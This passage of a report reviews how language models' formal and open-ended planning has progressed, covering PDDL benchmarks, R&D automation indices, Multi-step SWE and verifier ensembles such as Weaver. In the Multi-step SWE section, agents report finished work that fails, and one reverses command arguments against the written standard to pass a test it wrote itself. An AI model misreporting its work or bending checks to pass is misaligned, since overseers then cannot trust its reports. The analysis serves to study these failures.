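- The objects are the van, the parcel and the three places.
- The initial state lists what is true at the start, such as the van being at the depot.
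- The actions are loading, driving and unloading. Each has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take the action, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.
- The goal is for the parcel to be in the town.

The standard language for writing such tasks is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file describes the types of object and the actions, and a task file gives the particular objects, initial state and goal. In PDDL, driving could look like this:

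```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?van ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?van ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?van ?to) (not (at ?van ?from))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark stand for any suitable object. The van must be at one end of a road, and after the action it is at the other end and no longer where it started.

A working plan is to drive to the warehouse, load the parcel, drive to the town and unload. A program checks a plan by starting from the initial state and carrying out each action in turn. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a checker that reads each action's syntax, tests its preconditions in the current state, and confirms that the goal holds at the end. A plan that begins by loading the parcel fails at the first action because the van is still at the depot. A plan that drives the empty van to the town breaks no rule but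 does not meet the goal. Many researchers use a program called VAL for these checks.

Checking a plan takes one pass through its steps, but finding one may require a long search. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are 100 billion billion sequences of 20 actions. Classical planners, search programs that read PDDL, avoid trying most of these sequences by estimating which states are closer to the goal.

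When plans are easy to check, it is also easier to train models to plan. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes using results from the plan validator VAL as rewards in reinforcement learning. If Wei is right that models improve fastest at tasks that are easy to verify, formal planning should be among the fastest-improving kinds of planning.

### The case that language models cannot plan

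Between 2022 and 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and their colleagues argued that language models could not plan reliably on their own. They tested models on PlanBench, a benchmark that includes Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks one at a time. The Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025), but models still failed many of them.

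The sceptics also replaced meaningful names in these tasks, such as "drive", with random words. The rules stay the same, so a classical planner does just as well, but some early models could not solve a single renamed task. The sceptics concluded that the models had been matching familiar patterns in text instead of working through the rules.

Their third argument concerned self-verification. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers, even though checking a plan is much easier than finding one. Feedback from a correct external checker did help. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommended using models to propose plans and other programs to check them.

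Asking models to write out their reasoning, or training them further on planning examples, did not overturn these findings. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* still concluded that even the best models it tested did not plan robustly.

### From no tasks solved to 245

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp published their study in November 2025 and later revised it to include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. The tasks were much harder than PlanBench's. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans exceeded 1,000 steps.

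Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL checked every plan. The team ran three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, on the same tasks, giving each 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline in this research, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition.

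The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved, first with the original names and then with random strings in their place.

| System | Original names | Scrambled names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
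| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0% |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 0% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 came out four months before GPT-5 but solved about a tenth as many tasks. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to GPT-5's training for problems that require reasoning. Some of the new plans were very long, including a 1,729-step plan from GPT-5 for a lift carrying passengers between floors.

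Every model that could solve any tasks still did worse when the names were scrambled, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell much less than DeepSeek-R1's or GPT-5's. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned for much longer on the scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes).

Scrambling the names does not fully rule out help from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but never recognised the other four. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group when the names were scrambled, so recognising a domain does not seem to explain why it did so well.

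### Where classical planners still do better

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu overall, but the results differ widely between domains. The next table compares Gemini with the best of the three classical planners in each domain, using the original names.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best classical planner |
|---|---|---|
| Childsnack: making sandwiches for children with allergies | 44 | 31 |
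| Spanner: collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 45 | 38 |
| Blocksworld: restacking blocks | 34 | 29 |
| Floortile: painting a floor with robots | 25 | 21 |
| Transport: delivering packages with several vehicles | 30 | 33 |
| Sokoban: pushing boxes to marked places | 15 | 22 |
| Miconic: moving passengers by lift | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers: coordinating planetary rovers | 16 | 34 |
| Total | 245 | 253 |

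No single planner solved 253 tasks, but running all three on every task would solve at least that many. This would still take little computing power, because each planner needs one processor core and typically solves a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of GPU memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, even where they solve as many tasks.

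The models did especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This works for any number of blocks, but it can move blocks that were already in the right place.

The study counted a task as solved if the model produced any valid plan, even one with unnecessary steps. A plan that sent a delivery van to the warehouse twice for one parcel would pass. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it. The models can't guarantee that a plan is shortest, or that they will find a plan whenever one exists.

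### Planning beside a general capability index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general ability. The table lists that score beside the number of planning tasks solved with the original names.

| Model | Released | Epoch index | Planning tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 114.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 157 |
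| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.5 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 145.8 | 161 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 205 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 233 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | 245 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, the index rose by 23 points and the planning score by 20 tasks. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the index rose by only 12.5 points, but the planning score rose by 185 tasks. Models typically stay near zero on a hard benchmark, improve quickly for a while, and then level off near the top, which is why Epoch AI fits each benchmark's scores to an S-shaped curve against the index. A steady rise in ability can therefore produce a sudden jump in the number of tasks solved, so these figures don't show that planning suddenly began improving many times faster than general ability.

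Planning tasks and index points also have no fixed conversion between them. Epoch AI chose the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150. Equal differences on the index are meant to represent equally impressive progress, but other measures of ability need not rise in proportion. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84 more planning tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 8.8 points higher on the index, but dividing one gain by the other wouldn't show whether planning kept pace.

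Comparing models with similar index scores is more informative. DeepSeek-R1 scores only about 2 points above GPT-4.1, and their uncertainty ranges overlap, yet it solved 157 tasks to GPT-4.1's 20. (Epoch AI gives a later version of DeepSeek-R1 a score of 142.0, which would widen the difference to 4.5 points.) DeepSeek-R1 was trained to reason at length before answering, while GPT-4.1 was not. This training seems to have improved formal planning more than it improved performance on the average benchmark in the index.

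Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers adopted this training and reasoning models began to appear. So planning was part of a broader acceleration. The comparison can't show whether planning improved faster than generation, because the index mixes many abilities and may include some planning.

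The planning series also stops well short of the strongest current models. On Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page, that model now has a score of 156 and ranks 38th of 240, while the best model has 173. (The score differs slightly from the one in the table because Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds results.)

### Two abilities within planning

A count of solved tasks doesn't show which parts of planning have improved. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for separate abilities using ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark with 1,040 questions of eight kinds about PDDL tasks. In the delivery example, a model might have to list every action possible now, predict what changes when someone loads the parcel, or find the first step that breaks a rule in a given plan. It might also have to name an action that can never become possible, or a fact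 that must become true in every successful plan, such as the parcel being in the van.

The team tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered in up to three ways: directly, after reasoning, or with files for tracking its search. The team then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

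With one ability, a model that is strong on one kind of question should be strong on the others, after allowing for difficulty. With two, a model can be strong on some kinds and weak on others. The version that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had two abilities, and a model needed both:

chance of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If a model has a 90% chance of success on the first part and 10% on the second, its overall chance is 9%. An alternative formula, in which strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, fit the data barely better than a formula with a single ability.

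Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning is working out which actions are possible in a given state and what each one changes. Structural enumeration means surveying the states that a series of actions could reach, to work out what can never happen or what must happen on the way to the goal. Larger models were much better at operational reasoning, and reasoning before answering improved it too. Neither model size nor reasoning before answering reliably improved structural enumeration.

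On questions about which facts can ever become true, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% when it reasoned normally and 70.0% when the team gave it a complete list of those facts. A partial list lowered its score to 36.9%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, it scored 35.4%, mostly because its programs described the task wrongly or missed states.

The evidence for exactly two abilities is weaker than the evidence that planning questions respond differently to model size. ACPBench-Hard already grouped its questions by type, which may have shaped the result, and versions of the analysis with more than two abilities predicted held-out answers slightly better. Models also got almost every question about impossible actions wrong, so these questions could hardly show a small improvement.

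### Does checking a plan go with making one?

Finding a plan's first faulty step depended mainly on operational reasoning. After reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B found the faulty step 93.1% of the time, but it correctly named an action that could never become possible only 6.9% of the time. Checking a plan only requires following its steps, while making one may also require working out which routes lead nowhere. As models get larger, their ability to check plans could therefore improve while part of their ability to make them lags behind.

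ACPBench-Hard can't confirm this directly, because none of its questions requires a whole plan. The closest type requires a useful next action, and these questions were only moderately difficult for both abilities. The result is also hard to apply to the strongest models. If structural enumeration is necessary for planning and doesn't improve with model size, Gemini 3.1 Pro should not have solved 245 difficult tasks.

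Larger commercial models may have acquired an ability that open models of up to 27 billion parameters lack. Or they may not need it, because they use strategies like the one in Blocksworld, which reaches the goal without surveying alternatives. Sokoban leaves less room for such strategies, since the player can push boxes but not pull them, and one bad push can make the goal unreachable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the best classical planner on Sokoban but better on Floortile, where robots can also trap themselves by painting tiles in the wrong order, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

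Models' internal activity may also contain information about a plan that their verdicts don't reflect. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from Qwen3.5 models' internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. The classifier reached 88% when predicting an action's effects. Some verification failures may therefore occur because models don't turn the information they have into a correct verdict, although a classifier can also detect information that the model doesn't use.

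### What remains of the sceptical case

The claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for tasks written in PDDL. It was fair for earlier models and, judging by GPT-4.1's 20 solved tasks, probably for models without reasoning training well into 2025. PlanBench has become easy for some newer models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved about 97% of tasks across four PlanBench sets, including two with disguised names.

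Progress has been uneven. In the same experiments, GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a system that wrote the task in PDDL and used other tools to solve it, even though Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 a higher index score than Gemini 3 Flash. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also found large differences between models. It tested four models on tasks in ordinary language and checked their plans against hidden PDDL rules. Prompts that asked for reasoning or an explicit plan raised success by up to 20 points for three of the models, but no prompting strategy helped Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Overall, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the agent's design.

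The argument about names still holds, but less strongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks without meaningful names, so the names help it somewhat, but it can clearly work from the rules alone.

The sceptics' case for external checking has held up better. A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, but a model can return an invalid plan that looks finished. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to reject such plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 360 answers, of which 245 were valid, and a user without a checker would have to work out which ones.

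It is less certain whether newer models can do this checking themselves. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) revisits the idea by giving a model the definitions of the actions and asking it to verify its plan step by step. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1% on finding faulty steps, which suggests that plan checking has improved since GPT-4. But those plans came from the benchmark rather than the model, and models are often more likely to accept their own mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues did not ask models to judge their own plans, so their study does not show how much of VAL's checking the best planners could do.

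## How fast has planning improved when the goal is open?

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants fewer customers to give up at the checkout. Nobody could write this as a PDDL task, because the owner hasn't said how many fewer would be enough or how much the shop may spend, and showing the delivery charge earlier might either reassure customers or put them off. If an agent decides to rebuild the payment page, the shop may find out only after months of work that the address form was driving people away.

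Research projects and large programs are hard to plan for the same reasons. VAL can reject a faulty delivery plan before it is carried out, but people usually have to judge a research plan by its results. When verification of those results is weak, planning is also hard to measure. Even reliable verification doesn't show how much of the result came from the plan and how much from its execution.

Benchmarks rarely test planning with an open goal. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that the tasks behind METR's time horizons leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating several projects at once with no clear definition of success. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* distinguished two levels of planning: choosing a research direction and planning an experiment in detail. In the shop, the first would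 be deciding to work on the address form, and the second would be deciding how to compare two versions of it.

### Who plans at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an R&D Automation Index that estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
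|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for instance by looking things up | Work much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of a task | Mostly drive the work and review all of it |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the output |
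| 5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so people still made the decisions in at least 64% of the work. None had reached level 5, where the AI would have to identify the problem, decide what work it required, and test and deploy the solution.

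At level 4, Claude plans how to carry out a request, but a person makes the request and approves the result. The index is evidence that Claude has taken over more of the detailed planning, but it is much weaker evidence about choosing directions.

The overall percentage also combines different activities. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks has six categories, which Envisioning gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Claude could lead 26% of the work by leading much of the building and running and none of the deciding. A breakdown by category, repeated over time, would come closer than any figure here to showing whether planning keeps pace with generation.

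The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved, because it counts only work that crossed the line between levels 3 and 4. If much of the work was just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of it across.

The ratings are also uncertain. Epoch AI calls its use of the scale quite subjective, and Anthropic had its own models rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Models often rate answers from their own model family leniently, and if the records include agents' reports on their own work, the ratings may repeat any exaggeration in those reports.

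Outside researchers from METR have since spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that its models' scores on a combined benchmark index had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but says much of it comes from people using models as research assistants. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

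Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but the rate of progress increased only 1.9-fold. The gap may exist because people still have to choose which experiments to run with limited computing power, which would make planning a bottleneck. But the employees may have overestimated their productivity, since the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

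Readers can't tell from the published evidence how fast planning has improved when the goal is open. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimated acceleration of AI R&D ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

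In September 2026, OpenAI said in a post titled *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

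That figure doesn't measure how often planning fails, because a person might step in to change the agent's approach, but also to fix a bug, grant access to a computer or point out a wrong result. It covers only tasks that succeeded, so it omits those that failed despite help. A record of why people intervened would show how much of the planning they still do.

### Judging a plan before anyone carries it out

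Anthropic has tested the choice of research steps more directly, by comparing what a person did next with what a model proposed at 129 moments in real research sessions. gentic.news reports that the best model's proposal beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) and 64% of the time in April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview).

Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model plans better than the company's researchers. On a random sample of moments, the model might well have done worse than they did.

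The increase is more informative than the level, provided both models faced the same moments. With 129 moments, chance would typically move each percentage by about 4 points, so the 13-point rise probably reflects some real improvement, though its size is uncertain. The rise also depends on the judgment of which step was better, and a judge swayed by fluent proposals would favour newer models.

Over a similar period, Anthropic's models improved greatly at speeding up training code, a task with an exact score. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The results for this task and for choosing between research directions have no common unit, so they can't show which ability improved faster. But the coding task gives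 a model immediate feedback on every attempt, unlike that choice.

Another way to test a judge of plans is to ask it about experiments with known results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model at the time, did no better than guessing, but a version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results and given a tool for finding papers was right 77% of the time. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, the trained GPT-4.1 scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts.

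General ability alone didn't make o3 a good judge of plans, but training on past results helped a weaker model considerably. If experts can barely tell which of two ideas will work, their approval is a poor standard for scoring a model's plans.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang found the same problem when people carried out the plans. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. The team randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

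After people tried the ideas, scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. People executed both kinds of idea, so the difference probably comes from the plans themselves. The model dates from 2024, and current models may plan better. But whichever model wrote the plan, a reviewer who reads only the proposal can think an appealing plan is better than it is.

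### Giving the model a plan

Many newer experiments test agents on a whole research project, so it is hard to tell what caused a failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

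The agents could evidently write and run the code, but a rejected result alone doesn't show whether an agent chose the wrong experiment, carried out a good one badly or failed to notice that its evidence was weak. Two papers are too few to estimate how often each happens. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give some agents the original authors' experimental plan and have others write a plan for people to carry out.

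Few research agents leave enough evidence for outsiders to do this kind of analysis. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Nine of the 24 systems could act on their own results without a person in the loop, but only one of those had an externally validated check inside that loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

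Models have improved quickly at tasks where researchers supply the plan. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. The model has to work out how to install and run the code, but the research question and experimental design are already set. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later.

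Sinha, Arun and colleagues isolated execution more completely in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list that paired words with numbers, then told them at each turn which words' numbers to add to a running total. The models only had to follow instructions without losing track, and didn't need to plan or know anything beyond the list.

Small models that made no mistakes at the start still failed much earlier than large ones. They also became less accurate when the conversation contained their own errors, and increasing their size did not remove this effect. Models trained to reason at length largely avoided it, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single response.

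The study also explains why a small improvement in execution can look like a big improvement in planning. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, then

number of steps completed half the time = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, so it can handle tasks ten times as long without planning any better. Some of the rapid growth in METR's time horizons could therefore come from models making fewer slips. Frequent slips can also hide good planning, because they keep an agent from carrying out a long plan successfully.

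### Building on earlier code

Software tasks can partly test whether an agent plans well for needs it can't foresee. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on the same code. In one task, the agent builds an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it to each later version up to 5.5. Version 5.3 changes how numbers work, so a design that was adequate for 5.1 may need extensive repair.

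At each step, the agent has two to four hours to handle a request, starting from the code it wrote before. An agent solves the task only if it passes the hidden tests at every step, and most of those tests also check that earlier features still work. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of steps but solved only 18.5% of tasks. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded in any of its four attempts.

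Across nine models, agents passed 70% of steps that followed a success and 14% of those that followed a failure. Poor early design could explain this gap, but so could an uncorrected bug that made later tests fail, or a task that was hard throughout. Starting each step from correct reference code would help separate these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

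Agents solved 15.0% of the tasks that asked them to make existing code faster, but only 2.9% of those that asked them to update a program through successive versions. The gap may partly reflect planning ability, because version upgrades demand more foresight when later requests change behaviour that earlier ones required. Upgrades may also be harder to check. An agent speeding up code can measure the speed and compare the output with the original, whereas an agent following a new language standard must first interpret the standard correctly.

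The records of failed attempts suggest that checking was a particular weakness. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left.

An agent's final report can be scored like any other verifier. Agents reported completion without mentioning a problem in 73% of passed steps and 52% of failed ones, so their reports had a TPR of 73% and a TNR of 48%. Such a report multiplies the odds that the step is correct by only 1.4. The figures for individual models show some improvement with ability:

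| Model | Whole tasks solved | Steps passed | Steps passed when the agent reported no problem | Factor by which that report raises the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 57% | 74% | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 49% | 62% | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 14% | 18% | 1.3 |

The two stronger models reported more accurately whether they had finished, but a quarter of the steps that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as complete still failed. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they ran in different agent software, which may affect how they report their work.

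Zeng and colleagues found that agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, even if their own tests repeated a misreading of the specification. For example, an agent working on an email server violated the written standard by reversing two arguments in a command to pass a test it had written. In successful attempts at the same steps, agents more often compared the program with something independent. In one such attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 found and built an outside test program, then fixed the errors it revealed.

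These failures are hard to classify as either planning or verification. Deciding to look for an independent test is part of planning, and deciding to stop requires judging whether the work is correct. An agent that can't tell whether it has reached a subgoal will carry out even a sensible plan badly.

### Does planning need a model of the world?

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that better language models won't solve this problem. In September 2026, he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, instead proposes giving an agent a learned world model, which predicts how a particular action would change a situation. The agent can then compare the predicted outcomes of several sequences of actions and choose the best sequence before acting.

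A language model learns mainly to predict text. LeCun contends that text leaves out much of what people and animals learn by watching and acting, such as how objects move when pushed. He has also argued that a model that produces its answer piece by piece accumulates errors, so the chance that the answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length.

The best evidence for his approach comes from robots. Assran and colleagues trained the world model V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Given a picture of the desired result, the system predicted the outcomes of possible sequences of movements, chose the one that should end closest to the picture, made the first movement and planned again. It could pick up and place objects in two laboratories where it had not trained.

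This result shows that a learned world model can guide actions without much robot data, but it doesn't show that language models can't plan. The task was also far from open, because a person supplied a picture of the goal and each plan was short. No comparable result shows that a learned world model can choose a research direction or design a large program.

Language models' recent progress counts against the stronger version of LeCun's argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, made valid plans for most of the formal tasks without a separate world model. The argument about accumulating errors also assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them. If Claude Opus 5.5 had passed each step of Multi-step SWE independently 56.8% of the time, it would have completed about 1% of eight-step tasks. It solved 18.5% of all tasks because its successes were concentrated in some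 of them.

Coding agents can also do without some predictions by trying things out. An agent that doesn't know what a change will do can make it in a copy of the program, run the tests to see the result, and undo it. A world model would have had to predict that result. Trying things out works when trials take few resources and can be reversed, and when the tests reveal the relevant consequences. If the shop tries a new checkout and loses customers, it can't undo the lost sales, so an agent planning that change would need good predictions, whether from a language model or from the kind of system LeCun proposes.

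## What does a separate verifier or planner model add?

In Multi-step SWE, an agent's own report that it had finished was weak evidence that the work was correct. A developer who wants a better check can ask the same model again in a new conversation, combine the verdicts of several models, or train a verifier for the job. All of these use computation that the generator could have used for more attempts. To be useful, a verifier therefore has to improve results more than those extra unchecked attempts would.

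### Asking the same model again

The simplest design gives a model the problem and its finished answer in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation without the reasoning that led to the answer. The model still has the same knowledge and blind spots.

Self-verification, in which a model checks its own answers, adds little by itself. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its first answers averaged 68.4% across the four benchmarks, and the answers it chose by self-verification averaged 68.2%. (The paper gives the self-verification average as 66.9%, which doesn't match the four scores.) Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, reached 72.2% without any checking.

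Checking each answer many times can help slightly. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model repeatedly check its own solutions to competition mathematics problems, then averaged the verdicts. This eventually beat majority voting by 1.7%, but took 64 times as much computation.

### Combining several weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system, Weaver, combines 33 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Some are reward models, and others are general models prompted to give a judgment. Their success rates differ by up to 37.5 points, so the bad models can outweigh the good ones in a plain average. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1%, hardly better than taking the first answer.

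Giving more weight to the more accurate verifiers raised success by up to 11.2 points over a plain average. But this requires knowing how accurate each verifier is, usually by comparing its verdicts with thousands of known answers. Learning the weights from only 1% of the labels reduced accuracy by 20.1% on average.

Weaver instead estimates accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose two verifiers check the online shop's patches, of which 60% are correct, and each has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%. Each accepts 66% of the patches. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept the same patch 44% of the time, but because both respond to whether the patch is correct, they do so 52% of the time. A verifier that flips a coin would agree with the others no more often than chance. Write p for the generator's accuracy. If the two verifiers' mistakes are independent, then

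share that both accept = p × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR₁) × (1 − TNR₂).

Weaver sets up equations like this for every pair of verifiers, then finds the true positive and true negative rates that best fit both the equations and each verifier's overall acceptance rate. It needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions, often five to ten, to estimate quantities such as p. It discards the least reliable verifiers and combines the remaining verdicts using Bayes' rule.

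| Method | Average score on the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved 82% of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have made over taking the generator's first answer. Even with an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger than that, it scored 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for majority voting.

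Weaver's main weakness is that it assumes verifiers make mistakes independently. Verifiers that make the same mistakes also agree more often than chance, and Weaver would count this agreement as a sign of accuracy. Iyengar's eight judges often accepted the same wrong answers, which suggests that shared mistakes are common. Weaver also performed poorly on a set of very hard competition problems, where few of the candidates were correct.

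Saad-Falcon and colleagues also fitted Weaver separately to easier and harder questions, sorted by the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. A user with new questions wouldn't know that ratio, so any gain from sorting might not carry over to them.

Running 30 or more verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a model with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added less than 1% to the compute needed to generate the answers. However, they trained it on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the remaining 20%, so a software team would probably have to train its own version on its own patches.

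### Training a verifier

Training can make a model a much more efficient verifier. Singhi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve training problems, then had GPT-4o explain whether each solution was right. GPT-4o was given the correct solution, which Llama would not have when checking new work. The team kept only explanations that reached the right verdict, balanced favourable and unfavourable ones, and trained Llama on them. The trained verifier matched the untrained one with up to 16 times less computation.

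A trained verifier can also overtake much stronger models, as Kong and colleagues' did when it judged proofs better than GPT-5.5. But it may fall behind if the generator keeps improving. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to prevent this by training a verifier and a generator of mathematical proofs in turn. Their method works as follows:

1. A model writes proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503, and mathematicians give a sample of them 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
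2. A verifier learns by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict its score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians' score.
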